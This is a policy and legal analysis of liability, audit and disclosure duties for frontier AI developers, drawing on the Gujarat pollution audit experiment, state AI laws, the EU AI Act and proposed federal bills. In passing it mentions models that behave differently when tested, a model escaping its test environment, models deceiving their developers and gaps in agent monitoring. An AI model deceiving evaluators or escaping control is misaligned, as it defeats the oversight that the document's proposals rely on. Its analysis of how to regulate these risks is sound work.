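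This closely fits the definition of compliance theatre, because the ministry had its document but the fire risk remained and the aircraft kept flying. The failure rested on the same mistake as the ten-year example, since three decades without a catastrophic fire are weak evidence about such a rare event. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not help, and the review also criticised it for endorsing the work without checking it properly.

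In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised a culture of "paper safety" across the military. He said that safety cases were too long and obscure, that the people who operated the equipment had too little input, and that auditors checked only the process. His earlier review had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", presumably so that writers would start by looking for danger, but a new name does not guarantee a change in attitude.

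Japan's nuclear industry had a similar weakness before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

Several researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, and Anthropic's risk reports already resemble them. The Nimrod case suggests that readers should ask whether the people who wrote such a document could realistically have reached the opposite conclusion. A developer that writes its report after choosing a release date would have difficulty showing that they could.

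### Rules that require companies to plan

There is also evidence that required procedures can work. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, analyses rules that require companies to plan for a public goal but let them choose how to reach it. A factory might have to find where its processes release toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce these releases. Such rules suit industries whose plants differ too much for a regulator to write one set of instructions for all of them.

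In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based regulations for toxic chemicals and the others did not. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used this difference to compare about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that were required to plan reduced their toxic releases more than the others and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of state and federal pollution prevention programmes, also found strong evidence that these programmes can affect toxic releases.

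These results are evidence that planning rules produce more than paperwork. A likely explanation is that some managers had never looked closely at what their plants were wasting, and found cheap ways to reduce it once they did. But the states chose whether to adopt the rules, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. The figures also come from the plants' own reports to the government, and a company that writes a plan only to satisfy the rules might also overstate its progress.

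*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) proposes regulating AI in this way. It compares fixed rules to guardrails, which work only where somebody knows the route in advance, and management rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold. Developers would have to identify possible harms, test for them, act on the results and repeat the cycle, and the rules could also require outside audits. Where a danger and its remedy are both well understood, a regulator could add a specific instruction, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details in response to a request for help with self-harm.

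As evidence, they cite the reductions in toxic pollution and a fall in foodborne illness after food companies were required to plan for hazards. They add that good results are "never guaranteed" and that companies have to keep updating their plans to stop risk management from decaying.

All of this evidence comes from harms that people can count each year, such as pounds of chemicals or cases of food poisoning. If the number doesn't fall, a manager knows the plan isn't working. For catastrophes, the Transportation Research Board's committee says that rules of this kind presume that steady attention to risk makes disasters less likely, even if nobody can prove it. The committee also thinks the rules will disappoint unless the regulator can enforce them and the companies can do the work. A new AI regulator might struggle to enforce them, because it would be checking companies that know far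 more than it does.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to get auditors to report honestly comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visited three times and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

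*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Evidently some auditors reported readings they had not taken. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

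The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left about half under the old system, chosen at random, and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
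- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings for particles in boiler smoke fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' repeat readings |
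|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old audit system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the smoke limit, but engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

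The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also affect the average. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

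The same team tested a more obvious reform, inspecting plants more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, but those plants complied only slightly better. An official looking at the paperwork would still have called the reform a success, because these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and to be cited for violations, as Duflo and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the study.

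The extra visits achieved little because the regulator was already sending inspectors to the plants where visits were most useful. It might make ten visits a year to the plants it expected to be dirtiest, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated, using a model based on the experiment, that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. Random checks worked better for monitoring auditors, because an auditor who doesn't know which reading an engineer will repeat has to take care over all of them.

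Gujarat's system would not transfer to frontier AI unchanged. It had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few organisations able to test their models. Random assignment would do less to keep auditors independent if, for example, only three were available and two of them used to work for the developer.

The other difference is that engineers could measure the smoke again to learn how much pollution the plant was producing, but outsiders who re-ran a developer's safety tests would not learn how well the tests predict a catastrophe. They could catch a false report, but if the model behaves differently whenever it treats a situation as a test, both sets of results could be honestly reported and still be wrong about how it behaves the rest of the time.

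### Whether AI developers keep their promises

Frontier developers have written most of their own procedures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and which safeguards it will add if a model reaches a threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

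California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own practices because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. Their report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, so the state's ability to check companies lags behind its reliance on them. Until California does so, the law has the weakness Edelman described, since the companies decide what compliance means. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to put as few commitments as possible in the framework.

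The broadest study of whether companies keep such promises covers an earlier set, made to the White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security without disclosing it, so these scores measure openness better than safety.

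Several disputes have been about whether a company broke its commitments. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a short safety report. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long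 periods.

OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the dispute shows a weakness in any law that enforces a company's own text. The company gets to explain what its unclear sentences meant, usually after it has decided to release the model. A court could reduce this problem by interpreting ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies.

A developer can also change a promise before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause unilaterally, arguing that this would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than keeping it with no intention of honoring it, but outsiders who had relied on this one could not enforce it. Anthropic would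 also count as compliant both before and after the change in a study of whether companies follow their current frameworks.

In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its AI agents. A reader of OpenAI's published framework could not have discovered these gaps.

Most of this evidence concerns whether developers do what they said they would. None of it measures how much safer the public is when they do, so it cannot show whether the frameworks are useful or only paperwork. Some safeguards can be tested directly, for example by paying outsiders to try to get past them. The thresholds are harder to test, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it is likely to cause a catastrophe.

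### Making a procedure harder to fake

The evidence supports some ways of designing a procedure much better than others.

| Design feature | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Somebody other than the company chooses and pays the checker | Tested in Gujarat as part of a package that worked |
| Unannounced re-checks of the checker's work | Tested in the same package |
| Higher pay for accurate checkers | Reports became more truthful when it began, but without a separate control group |
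| More random inspections of companies | Tested in Gujarat, with little effect |
| Mandatory planning | Studies of American states show less pollution, but there is no such evidence for catastrophes |
| Reporting of near misses | Recommended by the Transportation Research Board |
| Recorded reasons for accepting a risk | Proposed for AI by Kierans and colleagues |
| Loss of legal protection for hidden findings | Written into a few laws, with little evidence of its effect |

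Duflo and colleagues tested the first three features together, so a legislature cannot assume that any one of them would work alone. They expected the features to depend on each other. If a plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. If the fee were too low, even an honest auditor could not afford to take the readings. The package also needed a regulator that acted on reports of violations. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants.

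Recent American policy on AI audits does not make auditors financially independent of the developers they audit. California's SB 813 lets developers pay their auditors, and the companies that promised the White House they would accept outside audits will hire the auditors themselves. A levy on developers could fund the audits instead, and a public body could assign the auditors. This would cost more than the present arrangement. Gujarat's flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, but the audit reports produced at the old price were mostly false.

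Taking away a company's legal protection when it hides a dangerous result is a reasonable idea, but it works only if somebody finds out. Suppose disclosing an alarming test result would cost a developer $20 million in delays, and it would lose legal protection worth $100 million only if caught hiding the result. Disclosure is then cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. Without whistleblowers or surprise checks, that chance might be close to zero, and the penalty would deter almost nobody. The developer must also keep its protection when it does disclose, or it would have more reason to hide the result.

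Near misses could partly make up for the lack of disasters to count. The Transportation Research Board's committee suggests that regulators and companies work together to track them, though it warns that they may not predict major accidents well enough to serve as legal targets. AI developers already have some incidents to record, such as the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026. A falling count would be encouraging only if outsiders could check it, since a company can also lower the count by reporting fewer incidents.

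Kierans and colleagues want developers to document the trade-offs they make between risks and other goals, and their reasons. Such records would help a judge check whether a procedure has ever changed a decision, which a developer could not easily show if the procedure were hollow. If a developer has assessed twenty models and never delayed a release, restricted a model or added a safeguard as a result, either all twenty were safe as they stood or the assessments were only paperwork. A developer that expected this check could briefly delay each release for show, so the judge would also need to see what it fixed during the delay.

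## Which of these duties could apply to frontier AI developers

Legislators have so far mostly required frontier AI developers to follow procedures. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have laws on frontier models in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to prove that a catastrophe is unlikely. The ordinary duty of reasonable care still applies, so a developer can comply with every statute and still lose a negligence case.

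### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger companies must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models inside the company.

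A developer discharges the duty by publishing these documents, keeping to its framework and reporting serious incidents. Its statements about risk must not be materially false or misleading, but the law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. It requires no audit, and the attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation.

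New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a negligence standard enforced in advance. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced most of the bill with California's approach. They also removed a requirement for outside audits, after months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

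Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. But the auditor checks whether a company followed its own standards, not whether those standards are good. The framework and audit duties do not start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

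Another law firm, Akerman, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison also exposes a weakness in relying on disclosure, because a city's residents, unlike investors, cannot opt out of the risk that someone will use a model to cause a blackout there.

These laws are alike partly because they follow what the companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. Legislators seem to have learned from developers what compliance looks like, much as Edelman found that judges learned it from employers.

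### The European duties

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together pull American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The paperwork is comparable, but the European duties go further. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, assess *and mitigate* its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A provider that writes a poor plan and follows it therefore complies with the Illinois law but may still breach the AI Act.

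Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with their duties. Companies that have not signed must show this some other way. The code calls for signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, but it allows a verbal grade such as "moderate" in place of a number. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, by criteria they largely write themselves. They must normally use outside evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

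Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for an intentional or negligent breach. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. An order to reduce a risk requires a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard resembles the evidence that the European court required in *Pfizer*, and it too can be met without a numerical estimate of the risk.

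| Rule | What discharges the duty | Is a probability needed? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a framework, and reporting | No | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No | A new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
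| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from January 2028) | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | No | An auditor the company hires, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | An estimate, which may be verbal | The European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms more critically, as an invitation to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The government has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,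 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), so the companies are choosing auditors before anyone has settled what controls the auditors should expect to find.

Breaking the accord carries no statutory penalty, but it could matter in a negligence case, because a promise made by six leading companies is good evidence of what the industry considers reasonable. In such a case, a signatory without an auditor in 2027 would need to explain why it had none.

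Critics were already calling for binding rules before the accord existed. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), many advocacy groups asked Congress to let the government set enforceable standards and to make independent audits compulsory. They objected that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a statutory duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. A duty to design "with the goal" of prevention sounds like what the International Court of Justice calls an obligation of conduct,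 which a company could discharge even if its model later caused a disaster. The bill would have to specify how much effort is enough.

Three other proposals had text by early December, and none is law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government stop dangerous models. They differ over what a developer must do first:

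- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Licensed private bodies would do the checking.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on private bodies but, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

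The SAFE AI Act would also introduce civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect after 18 months.

The government has some power to act in the meantime. The Office of Rep. Lieu says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities, and calls the method awkward. An export law is designed to keep technology from foreigners, so it is a poor tool for deciding how much testing is owed to people in the US, such as those who live near a power company.

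### One model under every rule

Suppose a developer with $30 billion of annual revenue has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. The developer cannot rule out that the model would materially help criminals cause a blackout across a large region, costing $200 billion. Expert estimates of the probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. For $50 million, the developer could limit the model to vetted customers and monitor their use until grid operators have repaired the flaws. Assume this would remove the danger.

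| Legal answer | Before internal use | Before release | After an incident | What would defeat the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Look for the danger and take cheap safeguards | Decide on the $50 million safeguard and record why | Restrict the model and warn those at risk | A cheap safeguard left out, or a costly one that rivals used |
| Strict liability | Nothing discharges it | Nothing discharges it | Pay | Proof that the rule applies and the model caused the loss |
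| Product liability | Usually nothing | Choose a defensible design and give warnings | Repair the model, in Europe, while still controlling it | Proof of a safer design, or of a danger that was already known |
| Precautionary duty | Study the danger | Take proportionate steps, such as a staged release | Reassess and tighten the limits | Disregarding plausible signs of danger |
| Reversed burden | Run the specified tests | Hand over the results | Explain its conduct | Missing or unreliable evidence |
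| Safe harbour | Follow the listed practices | Publish the listed documents | Show that it kept to the list | A departure from the list, or recklessness |
| State disclosure laws | Assess internal use as its framework promises | Publish a report | Report the incident, if it meets the definition | A misleading report, or a broken promise in the framework |

The expensive safeguard hardly matters at the first stage, because the developer can take other precautions, such as disconnecting its test machines from the internet, logging what the model does, limiting who may use it and protecting the weights from theft. Under the reasoning in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, it must take such steps against a small but real risk unless it has a good reason not to. An OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so no frontier developer can plausibly call an escape fanciful.

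The statutes are weaker on internal use. SB 53 requires the developer to report its assessment of the risk from internal use to the state, but gives nobody the power to stop that use. The EU's AI Act largely exempts a model that its provider uses only for internal processes. Among the federal proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would require someone other than the developer to test the model first.

The wide range of estimates does not always prevent a jury from deciding which safeguards a developer should have used before release. A safeguard that would remove the whole danger is worth up to $2 million on the lowest estimate and $2 billion on the highest. A jury could therefore require one that costs less than $2 million without deciding which expert was right, and no expert's estimate would justify one that costs more than $2 billion.

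The Hand formula can also require partial measures. Suppose that giving grid operators a private list of the flaws a month before release would cost $500,000 and halve the danger. On the lowest estimate, this would avert $1 million of expected harm, so a developer that didn't do it could not defend itself with the Hand formula on any of the estimates. Requiring every precaution that is worth taking on the lowest estimate is probably the most useful thing a court can do when the range is very wide.

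The $50 million safeguard falls between the two limits, where the duties lead to different results. A claimant in negligence may be unable to prove that the odds of harm exceeded the break-even point of 1 in 4,000, but could show that a comparable company had restricted a comparable model, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Under strict liability, the developer decides whether to adopt the safeguard, and will skip it if it believes the lowest estimate. A precautionary duty would require some staged release, because the developer's own tests provide a scientific basis for suspecting danger. Those tests would also make the development-risk defence hard to plead in Europe.

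Under the state laws, the developer could publish its report and still release the model, and the report might not even have to mention the blackout. The three laws cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks that a model carries out autonomously, and models that escape their developer's control. An attack on a power grid by criminals directing a model therefore seems to fall outside the definition of a catastrophic risk, as it fell outside Illinois's defeated immunity bill. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would narrow the gap by adding cyber to the list of weapons. The European code already requires signatories to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

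Most developers' frameworks cover hacking, and a state can probably enforce them. But California's maximum penalty for one violation is only $1 million. If the developer had promised to restrict such models and then dropped the restriction to save $50 million, it would be $49 million better off even if it was certain to be caught. In Europe, the maximum fine of 3% of its turnover would be $900 million, so breaking the promise would pay only if the chance of that fine was below about 6%.

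Suppose the attack happens. A signatory of the European code must make a first report within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. An American developer may have no duty to report, because its model neither acted alone nor escaped. Even an escape may not be reportable unless someone was hurt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, though they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists loss of control as an incident without mentioning injury. That seems a better rule, because an escape that hurts nobody is a warning a regulator would want.

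Blackout victims would also struggle to recover their losses, because most would be purely financial, and American courts usually don't award damages for such losses in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied compensation to local businesses that lost customers when a leak from a gas storage facility near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. If $150 billion of the $200 billion loss was lost business, the developer could be liable for only $50 billion. It would then have a financial reason to buy the $50 million safeguard only if it put the odds of a blackout above 1 in 1,000, four times the break-even point for society.

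Courts may also cut back a duty because too many people were hurt. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a man fell on dark stairs in his apartment building during New York's 1977 blackout. The electricity company had been grossly negligent, but its customer for the building's common areas was his landlord. New York's highest court held that the company owed him nothing for the fall, because it wanted to keep liability within manageable bounds. The court thus treated the number of possible victims as a reason for less liability, although a larger loss calls for more care under the Hand formula. A developer would certainly cite the case.

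### What courts could do now, and what needs a statute

The best rule depends on how the harm occurs. Product liability works reasonably well for injuries to a chatbot's own users, and American and European law can already handle many of these cases.

The case for strict liability is stronger for break-ins by a model that its developer is running itself than for the examples supporters usually start with. No customer or criminal comes between the developer and the victim, so causation is easier to prove. The developer gets most of the benefit of its own experiment, which answers much of Ramakrishnan's worry about public benefits. The losses will often be small enough for the developer to pay. An escaped model also resembles the water in *Rylands v Fletcher* more closely than a released one does. But the traditional rule covers physical harm, and a hacked company mostly loses data and money.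 The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions would suit these cases if its final text covers such losses.

Negligence is the better rule when criminals misuse a model after its release, because a court can weigh the model's value to defenders against the harm. When a catastrophe would cause more harm than any company could pay for, no rule about damages is enough, so the main duty has to apply before release.

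Judges could go some way without any new law:

- They could hold that a developer owes a duty to outsiders during testing and internal use, and that releasing a model can itself be careless.
- They could treat a breach of the company's own framework as evidence of carelessness.
- They could define foreseeable harm broadly, as Abungu proposes.
- They could make a developer that carelessly kept no logs disprove causation, as the hotel in *Haft* had to.

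All four develop existing negligence law. A court could in theory also class frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. The precedents weigh against this, but a developer would be unwise to plan on either result.

Only a legislature can require approval before release, give inspectors access to unreleased models, compel insurance or create a fund for victims. It is also the right body to decide who bears the financial losses of a blackout, a question judges have been reluctant to settle. Model legislation exists for some of this, including the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill (2026). The institute's companion bill on product liability would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the AI model in a substantial and unforeseeable way.

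### Combining the duties

Because each duty fails at a different point, the serious proposals combine several. The most natural combination starts with a duty to investigate. A statute would list dangers to test for before internal use and before release, and let a regulator add others. If the results were alarming or unclear, the developer could proceed only in steps. In the power-station case, grid operators would get the model first, so the people who most need its help would not have to wait. Proceeding in steps would also produce the records a court would need later to decide a negligence claim.

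A duty to investigate is only as effective as the tests used to meet it. A model that behaves differently when tested could pass them all, leaving the developer with a clean record to show a jury. Legislators could partly address this by requiring measures that work whatever the tests find, such as logging and securing the model's weights. But an investigation may still miss a danger, so legislators should not let a clean result count as proof of safety.

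Someone also has to check the developers' work, and the federal proposals differ on whether that should be the government or licensed private evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for frontier AI rules, notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government evaluation could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The small number of labs also favours government evaluation because private evaluators with five possible customers would be reluctant to offend any of them.

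The main objection, from the same commentary, is that a government testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The rule for what happens when the agency is late may matter more than any standard it applies. If a frontier AI law let models through by default, as American chemicals law once did with new substances, companies could release models before testing was finished whenever the agency fell behind. If the law made companies wait, a shortage of evaluators would delay releases. Making companies wait is safer, but a legislature that chooses this rule has to pay for the evaluators.

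Developers would still be liable for harm that the tests and checks missed. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI on SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, argues that developers should face consequences for a catastrophe even if the state cannot prove that their safety plan was inadequate, because otherwise they will focus on ticking boxes instead of making the system safe. The Future of Life Institute takes the same view. Its strict liability bill would supplement negligence and product liability, and would stop companies from forcing victims into private arbitration.

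A regulator's approval could count as evidence that a developer took care without ending the developer's duty. *Wyeth* is a better guide than *Riegel* for frontier AI, because a developer goes on learning about its model after approval. The approval could lose its value as evidence if the developer withheld a test result or ignored a later warning. A developer could fairly answer that it followed every instruction, passed every test and received permission, and that the regulator should share the blame. *Riegel* gives that argument some force where the review was thorough.

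The remaining difficulty is defining the liability standard. The blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed included liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, but only as a single principle. The Institute thinks the other obligations would have force only if that principle were turned into a workable standard. Judges could start with the lower end of the experts' range of risk estimates, as in the power-station case, and require every safeguard that is worthwhile even at that level of risk. The more expensive safeguards would remain in dispute, and a legislature would have to decide whether it would rather risk requiring unnecessary ones or omitting necessary ones.

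Congress could also remove parts of the combination. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, whereas the three published proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. If the override covered injury claims as well as regulation, the effect of the new duty of care would depend on the government's willingness to enforce it.
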